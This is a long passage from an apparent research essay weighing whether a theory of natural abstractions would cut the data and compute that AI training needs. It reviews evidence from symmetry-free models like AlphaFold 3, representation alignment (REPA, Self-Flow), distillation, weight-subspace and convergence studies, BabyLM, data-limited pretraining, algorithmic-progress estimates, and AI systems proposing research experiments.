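The most prominent system to drop built-in symmetry is AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins and the molecules they bind to. AlphaFold 2 gave each amino acid its own position and orientation, and described its side chain by a set of angles. In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (2024), Abramson, Adler and colleagues describe replacing this with a network that works directly on atomic coordinates and has no equivariant processing. Instead, they applied random rotations and shifts during training.

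They did this because removing most of the complexity from that part of AlphaFold 2 had only a modest effect on accuracy, and because the old description suited proteins but was awkward for DNA, drugs and other molecules that aren't made of amino acids. AlphaFold 3 was more accurate than AlphaFold 2 on proteins and covered many more kinds of molecule.

This doesn't prove the symmetry was useless, because the developers changed many other things at the same time. They also kept a lot of structure. Most of AlphaFold 3's processing still goes into updating a table with an entry for every pair of components in the molecule, much as in AlphaFold 2.

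*SimpleFold* (2025) goes further and predicts how proteins fold using only general-purpose transformer blocks. The largest version has 3 billion adjustable numbers and is competitive with the best specialised systems. But most of its training structures, about 9 million, were predicted by earlier models rather than measured in experiments. Some of the knowledge that designers built into those models could therefore have reached SimpleFold through its data.

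Other developers have made similar moves, especially for systems that generate molecules and materials. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) attributes the trend to simpler designs that need less computing and perform similarly. It also notes that these applications involve only a few symmetries, including ones that transformers learn efficiently. This approach might work less well for structure that is hard for transformers to learn, such as the parity rules on which gradient descent fails.

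*Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026), a tutorial, says that equivariant networks can be hard to train and that the main bottleneck in industry is often the time people spend on development and debugging. A theory of abstraction that required a complicated new kind of network would face the same obstacle, even if the network needed less training data.

### Factors and objects

Symmetries are unlike everyday concepts such as "apple", which experiments with factors and objects may match more closely. Two large studies from 2019 had conflicting results on whether disentangled representations, which store factors such as an object's size and colour separately, reduce the data needed for later tasks.

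Francesco Locatello and colleagues, who proved that disentanglement is impossible without further assumptions, also trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets. They tested how many labelled examples a simple classifier needed to predict the factors from each model's representation. The classifier did not reliably need fewer examples when the representation was more disentangled.

Sjoerd van Steenkiste and colleagues, including Locatello, used a harder test in *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* They trained 3,600 networks on puzzles like those in IQ tests, where the solver picks the picture that completes a grid. Networks that started from more disentangled representations did learn from fewer examples.

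The difference between the tasks may explain the disagreement. A classifier that only has to report an object's size can usually extract it from a mixture of size and colour. A puzzle solver has to notice that size stays constant along a row while colour changes, which is easier if the two are already represented separately. If so, a theory that separated concepts correctly would help most with tasks that combine them in new ways.

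*Efficient Exploration and Discriminative World Model Learning with an Object-Centric Abstraction* (GX-Chen, Marino and Fergus, 2025) describes MEAD, a method for game-playing systems that are given a list of the items in a scene and the state of each one, such as "potion, in inventory". MEAD learns to predict whether an attempt to change one item will succeed, then plans a route to its goal through the changes most likely to work.

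This is a much smaller problem than predicting everything that could happen next. If there are ten items and each can be in one of four states, there are 1,048,576 possible combinations but only 40 ways to try to put one item into one state. MEAD only needs to estimate the chance that each attempt will succeed in the current situation.

MEAD learned with about a tenth as much experience as Dreamer-v3, a strong general method that also learns a model of its world. Dreamer-v3 needed hundreds of thousands of game frames, while PPO, a standard method without such a model, needed about 10 million. All three had the same list of items, so these differences come from how well each method used this abstraction. Having the abstraction at all also helped a lot. In some very difficult exploration games, several methods that worked from the raw game still performed poorly after 50 million steps.

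These savings are encouraging for premise 3, but the researchers supplied most of what a theory of abstraction would have to find. In the main experiments, the systems received the list of items and ready-made skills for changing them. GX-Chen and colleagues later showed that a network can learn the list from labelled examples, and that the systems can learn the skills by trial and error. They left the problem of discovering the items without labels to future work.

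Finding the objects may be most of the problem. In *Abstraction for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Shanahan and Mitchell attribute the field's poor sample efficiency to systems' inability to form sufficiently general abstractions. They also quote the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, who called dividing the world into objects "an *achievement* of intelligence, not a premise". A theory that only told designers to use objects would still leave the learner to find them.

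### The bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that AI researchers had repeatedly built their own knowledge into systems, and that general methods with more computing power had then overtaken those systems. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh write that the essay is usually interpreted to mean there is little point in building in structure such as symmetry, because a large enough network will learn it.

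In *The Plan − 2023 Version*, John Wentworth argues instead that the hand-coded systems failed because researchers chose how to divide up the world themselves, and mostly chose badly. In his view, large-scale training succeeded because it let networks learn the natural divisions, although in a form that people can't easily see. He would like to make those divisions visible.

If the usual reading is right, a correct theory of abstraction would give a temporary advantage that disappeared with scale. If Wentworth is right, the failure of hand-coded concepts is weak evidence about how the correct ones would do, and the correct ones might keep helping. But his reading also implies that large networks already have many of the correct concepts, so the theory would have less to add.

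Several of the experiments fit Wentworth's account of why hand-coding fails, in that built-in structure caused problems when it was wrong or too narrow. In Adly's work, the wrong symmetry did harm and the right one helped. The fixed cutoff for atoms was less flexible than what a transformer learned, and AlphaFold 2's description of amino acids didn't suit other molecules.

Rotational symmetry is harder to explain this way. It holds exactly for molecules, yet AlphaFold 3's developers removed it from the network because they could do well without it. This favours the usual reading, at least for structure that networks learn easily. The growing advantage that Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found is evidence against that reading, but the networks they compared differ in other ways, so it is unclear how much of the advantage comes from symmetry. On balance, the experiments support Wentworth's explanation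 of past failures better than they support a lasting advantage for correct concepts.

Symmetry is also an unusually favourable case, because designers know the rotations exactly and can produce a rotated copy of any example with very little computation. The equivalent for a natural latent would be to change everything about an example except the latent. The resampling method can do this in principle, but only for a learner that already has a good model of the data and would therefore need the extra examples much less.

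## Experiments with representations borrowed from another model

If networks converge on the same abstractions, a new network should need less training when it borrows representations from one that has already learned them. Researchers have tried this in several ways, in one case cutting the number of training steps by a factor of 28. These results are good evidence that having the right representation early reduces the training needed. They are weaker evidence that a theory would help, because the representation nearly always came from an already trained network.

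### Representation alignment

A diffusion model is an image generator that learns by recovering photographs from copies mixed with random noise. To do this well, it needs an internal representation of what each photograph shows, and this representation takes a long time to form.

Yu, Kwak and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Alignment for Generation*, sped this up with a method called REPA, which uses a separately trained vision model, usually DINOv2. DINOv2 receives the clean photograph and produces a list of numbers, called features, for each small patch. The generator receives the noisy version. After the generator's eighth layer, a small extra network translates its internal numbers into DINOv2's format, and the training loss includes a term for how well the two match:

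loss = denoising error − λ × average similarity of the features

Here λ sets how much the match counts, and Yu and colleagues mostly used 0.5.

FID measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real images, so a lower score is better. A generator with 675 million parameters (adjustable numbers) reached an FID of 7.9 after 400,000 steps with REPA. Without REPA, the same network scored 8.3 after 7 million steps. The widely quoted speed-up of 17.5 times comes from the ratio of these step counts.

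The figure is for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and for images generated without guidance. Guidance is a technique that makes the output fit the requested category more closely. The saving was about sevenfold with guidance, and about eightfold for an older generator design without it.

REPA reduced the computation needed for training, but both networks learned from the same images. At 256 images per step, the 7 million steps without REPA are about 1,400 passes through ImageNet, and the 400,000 steps with it are about 80. The result supports premise 4, on computation, more directly than premise 3, on data. The speed-up also doesn't count the computation used to train DINOv2, whose training relied heavily on ImageNet.

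### What the generator gains

Researchers call the vision model the teacher and the generator the student. Yu and colleagues found that teachers whose features were better for recognising objects also tended to produce better generators. Singh, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *What matters for Representation Alignment*, tested this on 27 teachers and found that recognition accuracy hardly predicted image quality (a correlation of 0.26, where 1 would be perfect). Spatial structure, meaning how much more alike neighbouring patches are than distant ones, predicted it much better, with correlations of about 0.85 to 0.89.

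In a more direct test, they mixed a summary of the whole image into the features of every patch. This raised the teacher's recognition accuracy from 70.7% to 78.5% but worsened the generator's FID from 19.2 to 25.4.

They then made two small changes to REPA. They removed much of what all the patches in an image had in common, and they replaced the translating network with one that processes neighbouring patches together. The table gives the FID after 100,000 steps with four of the teachers.

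| Teacher | REPA | With both changes |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-B | 19.06 | 16.96 |
| DINOv3-B | 21.47 | 16.26 |
| WebSSL-1B | 26.10 | 16.66 |
| PE-Core-G | 32.35 | 18.19 |

The choice of teacher made a difference of 13 points with ordinary REPA, but only about 2 after the changes. One explanation is that the four teachers had learned much the same useful information but stored it in forms that differed in how easy they were to pass on. That would be good evidence for premise 1, that learners converge. It would also mean that the form, which the theory of natural latents leaves open, matters a lot. A less interesting explanation is that all four generators were close to the best score possible in so few steps.

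To find out what the student lacks, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Visual Generators Need from Teachers*, worked out what each layer of DINOv2 adds to the layers before it. They then measured how much of that a linear formula could recover from a generator trained without a teacher. After 400,000 steps, the formula recovered about 20% of what the third layer adds, but less than 5% of what the ninth and twelfth add.

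They also ran 14 short training runs, each matching a different target from the teacher or a different layer of the student. Matching tended to help more when the student lacked more of the target (rank correlation 0.92) and less when the student and teacher were more similar (correlation −0.85). In one run, matching something the student had already mostly learned made its images slightly worse.

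This bears on premise 5, that developers would not get the same gain anyway. Ordinary training learned some of the simpler abstractions but very little of the deepest ones, which fits the narrower argument that existing systems learn some abstractions late. The generator may have stored the missing information in a form that a linear formula can't recover, but the gains from alignment suggest that it was at least not using that information well.

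### When the benefit stops

Matching a teacher helps early in training and can do harm later. *REPA Works Until It Doesn't* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared the changes that the matching term and the denoising error would each make to the network. For nearly clean images, the two pushed in similar directions for about the first 200,000 steps, then in almost unrelated directions until about step 400,000, and after that against each other. Switching the matching term off at step 400,000 led to better images than leaving it on, but switching it off at step 100,000 led to worse ones.

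The likely reason is that a vision model discards fine texture, which it doesn't need to recognise objects, whereas a generator has to reproduce it. The early gain was almost the same when the teacher received blurred photographs, so the student seems to benefit from the teacher's overall layout of the scene rather than its details.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues built a method on this finding. The method also matches which parts of the image each patch draws on, and it stops all matching after 250,000 steps. At that point the generator had an FID of 8.39, slightly better than the 8.61 they list for an unaligned network after 7 million steps, which gives the factor of 28. After 500,000 steps it reached 5.31, whereas ordinary REPA needed 4 million steps to reach 5.90.

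A theory of natural abstractions might run into the same problem. A natural latent leaves out any information found in only one part of a system, such as the exact grain of a patch of bark. Even if the theory identified the right concepts, enforcing them throughout training could hold a generator back.

### Generators without an outside teacher

Stronger or more specialised outside teachers do not always help. Chefer, Esser and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Flow Matching for Scalable Multi-Modal Synthesis*, found that stronger versions of DINO made REPA's images worse. For video, training with either of two teachers that seemed better suited than DINOv2 gave worse results than training without a teacher. For audio, a specialised teacher brought no overall benefit.

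The paper's own method, Self-Flow, has no outside teacher. The student network receives an image with some patches noisier than others. A second copy of the network, whose parameters are a running average of the student's, receives a cleaner version of the image, and the student learns to predict that copy's features. After 4 million steps on ImageNet, Self-Flow had an FID of 5.70, against 5.89 for REPA (lower is better). When generating images from text, a Self-Flow network with 625 million parameters did better than a REPA network with a billion.

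Chefer and colleagues thought mixing noise levels helped because the network learned to use the cleaner patches to work out the noisier ones. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From SRA to Self-Flow*, tested this by preventing patches with different noise levels from exchanging information. After 800,000 steps, the FID was 25.06 with the block and 25.19 without it, so the exchange can't have been the main benefit. They concluded that mixed noise works mostly as data augmentation, giving the network more varied versions of each photograph.

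Learning from the averaged copy still matters, since removing that part of the loss worsened the FID by more than 4 points in Chefer and colleagues' experiments. But Self-Flow's success is evidence against premise 5, because developers got at least as large a gain on ImageNet by changing how the network trains, without knowing in advance which features it should have.

### Distillation

In distillation, a small network learns from the outputs of a larger one. These outputs carry more information per example than ordinary labels do. The label for a picture might be just "apple", while the larger network's output might be 70% apple, 25% pear and 5% ball, from which the small network can also learn that apples look more like pears than like balls.

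How much the extra information helps the student depends on how much data and computing have already gone into training the teacher. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) finds that, for a student of a given size and a given amount of computing, distillation does worse than ordinary training unless the teacher is large and well trained. Training the teacher on more text improves distillation relative to ordinary training.

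*Don't Retrain, Align* (2026) reports a result on how much data a teacher can save when the student matches the teacher's internal features instead of its outputs. The paper converts an ordinary language model, which writes one word after another, into a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in missing words using the text on both sides. During the conversion, an extra term in the loss keeps the features in each layer close to those of the original model.

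With this term, a model trained on a tiny subset of the data solved more HumanEval programming problems than one trained on the full data for the same number of steps. The paper takes this to mean that diffusion language models usually need so much training because they have to relearn representations that ordinary language models already have.

That result is encouraging for premise 3, but the student began as a copy of a trained language model and only had to learn a new way of producing text. The experiment shows that changing how a model uses its representations can take very little data. A student that started with random parameters and a list of the right concepts might need far more data.

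### Shared directions in weights

The methods so far borrow from one teacher at a time. Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, instead looked for what hundreds of trained networks have in common. They compared the networks' weights, the numbers that training adjusts, rather than their responses to particular images or sentences.

For each layer, they collected the weights from many networks of the same design, subtracted the average, and found the directions in which the networks differed most. A few directions accounted for most of the variation. For 500 image networks, for example, they kept 16 directions per layer and used only those to rebuild five networks that they had left out of the calculation. The rebuilt networks averaged 87.8% accuracy, against 91.3% for the originals.

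To learn a new task, a network can keep the shared directions fixed and learn only how much of each to use. One test trained 10,000 parameters this way instead of 86 million. Average accuracy over five image tasks fell from 94.5% to 91.1%, with the largest drop in recognising flowers, from 98.8% to 90.1%. On a set of language tasks, the method trained twice as fast as LoRA, a standard way to adapt a model without retraining all of it, with about the same accuracy. Storing the 500 image networks as combinations of their shared directions took about a hundredth of the memory.

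These savings are in trained parameters, time and storage. The experiments don't show how much less data a network needs, though a network with fewer parameters to train often needs less.

It is also unclear how much the shared directions reflect natural abstractions. The hypothesis is about very different learners, but these directions are specific to one network design, and Kaushik and colleagues note that no method yet exists for comparing them across designs. Many of the networks were also adapted from the same starting model, so they could have inherited some of the similarity. A better test used nine image networks trained from scratch on different datasets. When rebuilt from shared directions, they averaged 77.9% accuracy, compared with 81.0% for the originals.

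Kaushik and colleagues ask whether anyone could find the shared directions with less data and computing. They leave this open, and it is close to the question of whether a theory of abstraction would make learning more sample-efficient. Their own method needs a large collection of trained networks.

### Evidence that models converge

Borrowing should work best if networks arrive at similar representations. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they called the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

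Cifuentes lists three proposed reasons. Training favours simple solutions, and there are fewer of those. Larger networks can represent more solutions, so two different designs are more likely to have a good one in common. And the more tasks a network has to do, the fewer representations are good for all of them.

The REPA experiments provide some independent evidence. Before any alignment, Yu and colleagues found that their generator's features already somewhat resembled DINOv2's, although one network had learned to remove noise and the other to describe images. The resemblance grew with generator size and training length. But even after 7 million training steps, the generator resembled DINOv2 less than other vision models trained without labels did.

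How much convergence researchers find depends on what they compare. Two networks may both place "apple" closer to "pear" than to "hammer", but one may put the hammer twice as far away as the pear and the other ten times as far. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds that networks order distances similarly, both among close neighbours and across the whole space of concepts. The similarity is much weaker when the distances themselves must also match. The study tested only one kind of large-scale structure, so other kinds might behave differently.

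Borrowing features from another model may require only loose agreement between the two models' representations. REPA trains a translating network along with the generator, so the two sets of features don't need to have the same geometry. Loose agreement would be a greater problem for a designer who wanted to write the correct features directly into a new network, because there may be no single correct geometry to copy.

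Cifuentes's theorems on machines with hidden states give the hypothesis some mathematical support. The theorems allow for the small differences in behaviour that arise because two networks never learn from exactly the same data.

The theorems apply to real networks only if the networks contain such machines. Cifuentes writes that experiments have partly found one of the two kinds the theorems cover. Nobody has yet found the other, the linear kind, although it would suit networks, which store information as lists of numbers. Training also doesn't guarantee that a network will learn the simplest machine, which is the one the theorems describe.

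### Shared data, senses and goals

When networks agree, the reason may be that they have absorbed the same human choices, rather than that the world has natural abstractions. Nearly all the networks in these experiments learned from photographs that people took or text that people wrote. People chose what to record, usually at the scale of everyday objects, and they often put the subject in the middle of the photograph. Satellite images and medical scans would broaden the data, but people also designed the satellites and scanners and decided where to point them. In REPA, the teacher and student even learned from many of the same photographs.

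Some evidence comes from outside this everyday range. The transformer that Kreiman and colleagues trained on atomic coordinates learned a rule about distance much like the one physicists use. However, its training data came from physicists' calculations, so it didn't learn the rule wholly independently of them.

*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that learners also need similar senses and goals to form the same abstractions. If one system has a colour camera and another has a black-and-white camera, only the first is likely to form the concept "blue". Another example has two agents that can change the colours of a grid of 36 pixels. One scores points for black pixels in the top half and white pixels in the bottom half, and the other for white pixels around the edge and black pixels in the middle. If both have to keep their programs short, the first will probably form the concepts "top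 half" and "bottom half", and the second "edge" and "middle".

A defender of the hypothesis replied in the comments that these agents are too limited to be a good test. People can't see infrared light or radio waves, but as science advanced they learned to detect both and found the concepts useful. On this view, each environment has a fixed set of natural abstractions. Simple agents use the few that suit their senses and goals, and more capable agents use more. The defender accepted that it would count against the hypothesis if highly capable, general-purpose agents failed to converge because their goals or constraints differed.

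The same dispute arises over the ideal gas, the hypothesis's best example. An observer with much finer instruments could follow individual molecules for a little longer, and for that time would want variables other than temperature, pressure and volume. This is a weak objection for gases, because chaos soon makes the molecules impossible to follow with any real instrument. It is much harder to say what plays the role of chaos for concepts like "apple" or "kosher".

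Developers whose student models work with the same kind of data as the teacher don't need to know which side is right, but the answer matters more in new fields. If convergence depends on shared human data, a representation learned from photographs may be of little use for unfamiliar kinds of measurement. The poor results with outside teachers for video and audio suggest that representations don't transfer easily even between familiar kinds of data, though the teachers' training objectives may also have been unsuitable.

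### The cost of the first model

Most of these savings leave out the cost of training the teacher. Suppose a teacher costs ten times as much to train as one unaided student, and borrowing from it makes each student 17.5 times cheaper. Ignoring the cost of running the teacher, developers save about 94% of the cost of each student, so they need to train 11 students before they come out ahead. Borrowing is well worth it with a teacher like DINOv2, which many groups reuse, but the first model in a new field has no teacher to borrow from.

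A theory that supplied the representation directly would remove the need to train a network first. Borrowed features sped up learning a great deal in these experiments, which makes it more plausible that such a representation would be valuable. The experiments don't show that anyone could write those features down without that training. DINOv2's features came from a long search through data, and that search may be most of the work however well we understand which features it should find.

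In one small exception, Singh and colleagues also tried REPA with SIFT and HOG, two hand-designed methods from 1999 and 2005 for describing images. HOG, for example, records the directions in which brightness changes in each small region. Both helped the generator, although less than the best of the trained teachers did.

So human knowledge of images was enough to provide part of the benefit without a trained teacher. But that knowledge was about edges and local patterns, and a theory of natural abstractions would need to provide similar knowledge about objects and other high-level concepts. Researchers could test this by computing target features from the theory, training a generator to match them, and comparing the total data and compute used with that of a generator trained alone. If computing the targets first required a good model of the images, as the resampling method does, the theory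 would save no more than an ordinary teacher.

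## What the theory would add to the progress AI developers already make

Premise 5 is that developers would not get the same gain without the theory. They already make their systems more efficient every year, so the theory matters only if it would give them something ordinary research wouldn't, or give it to them sooner. Language models still use far more data than people do, which leaves plenty of room for improvement, but developers have other ways to reduce the amount they need.

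### The gap between people and language models

*The sample efficiency black hole*, an essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, assumes that people hear and read about 2,000 words an hour. That comes to about 200 million tokens by adulthood, where a token is a word or part of a word. Leading language models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. A model trained on 10 to 100 trillion gets 50,000 to 500,000 times as many tokens as a person.

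The comparison leaves out what people learn through their senses. If a child's eyes took in three useful pictures a second for 100,000 waking hours, and each picture counted as 250 tokens, the pictures would add 270 billion tokens and shrink the gap to between 40 and 400 times. These figures are guesses, and children who are blind from birth still learn to talk fluently, so pictures can't be the main reason that people need so few words.

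Evolution also gives people a head start, but it can't have given them the equivalent of a training set. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which hold at most 750 megabytes, while 10 trillion tokens of text take up about 40 terabytes. The genome does have room for a good way of learning and some useful expectations. This is mildly encouraging for a theory of abstraction because it suggests that the right biases have a short description, although they may suit human brains in particular.

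People also choose what to find out next. Suppose a learner wants to find a metal's melting point to the nearest degree, and knows it is between 0 and 1,000 degrees. A learner who picks each temperature to halve the remaining range needs at most ten tests, while one who is given temperatures at random needs about 1,500 on average. A child chooses tests by pointing at things and asking what they are, but a language model in its main stage of training takes whatever text comes next. Knowing the natural abstractions would not by itself provide this saving.

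Language models learn much more than any one person, including dozens of languages and most of the professions. But Patel points out that they need a lot of practice even at a single skill. Developers pay hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and marking schemes, and a model may attempt each problem hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student would attempt it once or twice.

Even if these objections together reduced the gap a thousandfold, a factor of 50 to 500 would remain. Most of the gap is in raw experience, not labels. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, notes in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that GPT-3 could learn a task from a few examples in its prompt. A trained language model is therefore in much the same position as the baby in the apple puzzle, and developers still have to reduce the experience it needs before the labels.

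### BabyLM

The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, is a competition to train the best language model on roughly as much language as a child encounters. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced the fourth round, which limits entrants to 100 million words in one track and 10 million in another, and adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) points out that with so little data, a model's inductive bias dominates what it learns. This makes BabyLM a good test of whether better biases can replace data.

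So far, general improvements in model design and training have done better than ideas about how children learn. In the first round of the BabyLM challenge, many entrants ordered the training text from simple to complex, and most of them gained little. The winners used an improved version of a standard transformer, and beat some models trained on trillions of words on the challenge's tests. In the second round, the winner combined two common training tasks, predicting the next word and filling in missing words. The organisers found that entries which used more computing power tended to score higher. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) reports that neither dialogue data nor reinforcement learning inspired by child development was enough to make a model communicative.

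Training on text in a sensible-looking order has usually not helped much. That is a reason for caution, because one way a theory of natural abstractions might help is by showing developers which concepts a learner should master first. However, none of these attempts was based on natural abstractions.

The challenge also only partly tests whether a model learns like a child. According to *BabyBabelLM* (2025), 39% of the text in the first round was the kind of language children encounter, and much of the rest came from sources such as Wikipedia. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes the main tracks as contests in syntax, so a high score doesn't mean a model has learned what a child knows about apples.

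### Training with limited data and unlimited computing

Developers have a growing reason to train models on less data. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that each year web text grows by 3% while the computing used for pretraining grows fourfold. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. The paper examines how good a model can get with unlimited computing but only 200 million tokens, which happens to be about as much language as Patel thinks a person encounters by adulthood.

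The obvious ways to use the extra computing, repeating the text more often and making the network larger, soon stopped working. When Kim and colleagues took either too far, the network fitted the training text too closely and got worse at predicting new text. A network with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

They fixed this with much stronger weight decay, which pulls each parameter towards zero unless the data keep pushing it away. The best setting for the largest networks was about 30 times the usual one. With stronger weight decay, performance kept improving as networks got larger.

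They then trained several networks separately on the same text and averaged their predictions. Together, three networks of 300 million parameters each did better than the estimated limit for a single network of any size. Earlier theoretical work suggests this is because one network tends to learn only some of the useful features in its data, and networks trained separately learn different ones.

Kim and colleagues estimate that combining these changes would require 5.17 times less data than the standard method. That figure is for the limit of infinitely many, infinitely large networks, but much of the gain remains in practice. A single network of 300 million parameters, trained to imitate eight others, kept 83% of the improvement from averaging. When they continued training an existing model on mathematical text, their method did better with 4 billion tokens than the default method did with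 73 billion.

These results count against premise 5, because neither weight decay nor averaging involves any knowledge of the world's concepts. Flapping Airplanes, a research company that launched in January 2026 with $180 million from investors, is also looking for ways to train large models on much less data.

Still, a fivefold saving in data is small compared with the gap between models and people. Closing a gap of 50,000 would take about seven such savings multiplied together, and a gap of 500,000 would take about eight. Kim and colleagues also needed more computing to achieve their savings, since training eight networks takes eight times as much computing as training one. A theory that reduced the data needed without the extra computing would offer developers something new.

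### Where the gains have come from

Most estimates of how fast AI methods improve measure savings in computing, not data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models evaluated on different tests on a single scale of capability, which lets researchers separate the effects of better methods and more computing. Epoch AI, an AI research organisation, reports from this analysis that each year developers need about a sixth as much computing as the year before to reach the same capability.

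At that pace, a discovery that halved the computing needed would put a developer about five months ahead of the trend, and a tenfold reduction would put it about 15 months ahead. A theory of abstraction would have to produce a very large reduction to change the course of AI development by years.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the recent growth in capabilities has come from better algorithms.

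The exact rate is uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that different assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates in which costs halve every six to eight months, and argues that they agree by accident, because two concern the cost of training models and the third concerns the cost of running them.

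It is also unclear what "better algorithms" consist of. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started from an earlier estimate that the computing needed to train language models fell 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern transformer and removed improvements one at a time. Most of the improvements saved less than half the computing, and all those tested, including the transformer itself, together reduced it only about eightfold.

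The missing gains seem to come from two changes that matter more at larger scales. One was the switch to transformers from LSTMs, an older design that reads text in order and keeps a running memory. To reach a modest level of performance, an LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing as a transformer, and to reach a better level it needed 29 times as much. The other change was to train models on more text relative to their size. An influential 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues had led developers to make their models too large for the amount of text they used.

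Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the computing budgets of 2023 and estimated a total saving of 3,360-fold. The two changes make up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. Their own networks had at most 29 million parameters, so the exact number depends on a long extrapolation, but they still found that a few changes outweigh many small ones when they varied the assumptions.

Better text is another candidate. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, by Patel and a co-author, compares data and model designs from 2019 with those from 2025. In training runs of 10^19 operations, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. In 2019, developers of open datasets collected web pages that Reddit users had recommended. By 2025, they were searching the whole web and training classifiers to predict which pages would most improve a model.

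The two studies are largely compatible, because transformers appeared in 2017, before the second comparison starts, and Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data. Together they suggest that progress came from one rare change of design, followed by years of better data filtering. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) makes the same point about filtering, but says new designs, training algorithms and reinforcement learning are starting to contribute more.

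This history affects premise 5 in two ways. Better filtering lets a model learn more from each token without improving the learner, so developers may have made few improvements of the kind a theory offers. And if most gains in design come from a few deep changes, a theory that led to another one could matter a great deal, though such changes have been rare.

Recent progress has been faster still. OpenAI has published how well 13 of its models, dating back to 2022, predict text from its own codebase. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than before. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) thinks OpenAI's models received two years of ordinary human research all at once, just as the company began to use more computing for pretraining. OpenAI also attributes most of the change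 to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to automation. Neither explanation involves a theory of abstraction.

### Whether any large gain began as theory

Neither of the two changes that Gundlach and colleagues identified came from a theorem about what networks should learn. Engineers designed the transformer for translation and found that it trained well on modern hardware. The 2022 correction came from training hundreds of models and fitting curves to the results. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a general reason why theory has lagged. AI developers can experiment on their systems in ways that medical researchers can't experiment on patients. They can train a system directly on the scores they use to judge it, so its performance can improve before anyone understands why.

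Kim and colleagues' work is a typical case. Theorists had already predicted, for a simpler kind of model, that larger models would keep improving if weight decay was set correctly. But Kim and colleagues found their settings by an extensive search, and the theory mainly helps explain why those settings worked.

Diffusion models are the best counterexample. In 2015, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues used mathematics from thermodynamics to design the first one. Their paper included a procedure that people could run, but it took five more years of engineering for other researchers to make the method generate excellent images. It then became the leading approach. The theory of natural latents is further from a usable method, because it describes what a natural latent is and how to test for one but has no general procedure for finding them.

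Theory has therefore produced few of the largest gains, so any particular theory is unlikely to produce one. But if one did, developers might have taken a long time to find the same improvement without it, by trial and error. Pachocki writes that deep learning has a long history of researchers missing simple insights for years.

### What large models already know

The most direct argument against premise 5 is that large models may already contain the relevant abstractions. According to OpenAI, pretraining creates a model's abilities, and later training mostly draws them out. If those abilities depend on the natural abstractions, a theory would describe abstractions that developers' models already have.

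Even so, a theory could save data if a model learns those abstractions late or inefficiently, as the unaided image generators seemed to do with the deepest features.

The theory would add less when developers can reuse the models they have. A company can use a trained model to teach the next one, to filter text, or as a starting point for further training. The theory would have to improve on both training from scratch and reusing the previous model, and for text and photographs, reuse already takes few resources. The theory is most likely to help in fields with no good model to reuse, such as a new kind of scientific measurement, or if developers want to go beyond the concepts their current models have.

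### AI systems that read the theory

Someone also has to turn a theorem into a training method, and AI systems might do this sooner than people would. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments on eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data. The model being tested proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second model, the same in every test, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt was limited to 40 hours on one graphics processor and five days in total.

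Jaffe and Sherburn compared each model with the best attempt by human experts on the same problem. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, reached a given score with 2.3 times less computing than the experts (error range 1.15 to 4.37). This measure of efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

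If someone proved that penalising the mediation error helps a network to find natural latents, an AI company could have AI systems test hundreds of versions of the penalty for less than one researcher's salary. At that price, the company wouldn't need to be convinced that the penalty would work in practice before trying it. Human researchers have left many published ideas untested because nobody had the time.

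The models' behaviour in these experiments is partly reassuring. Jaffe and Sherburn had another model classify 540 of the solutions. Those from attempts below half the experts' efficiency mostly tuned a known recipe. At or above that level, most combined several published methods, using each much as its authors had described it. None contained a truly new component, and neither did about 1,600 further experiments from the best attempts. The human experts didn't invent anything either. Of their solutions, 72% combined published methods, 20% tuned a known recipe and 8% changed a published method.

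Current AI systems are good at using published methods, but someone has to turn a theorem into a method first. That means deciding how to divide the data into parts, how to estimate the errors without much computation, and where in the network to apply the penalty. This work is closer to changing or inventing a component than to using a published method. AI systems seldom do either, although the newest ones change components more often than their predecessors did. Publishing a working algorithm would therefore help AI systems much more than publishing a proof.

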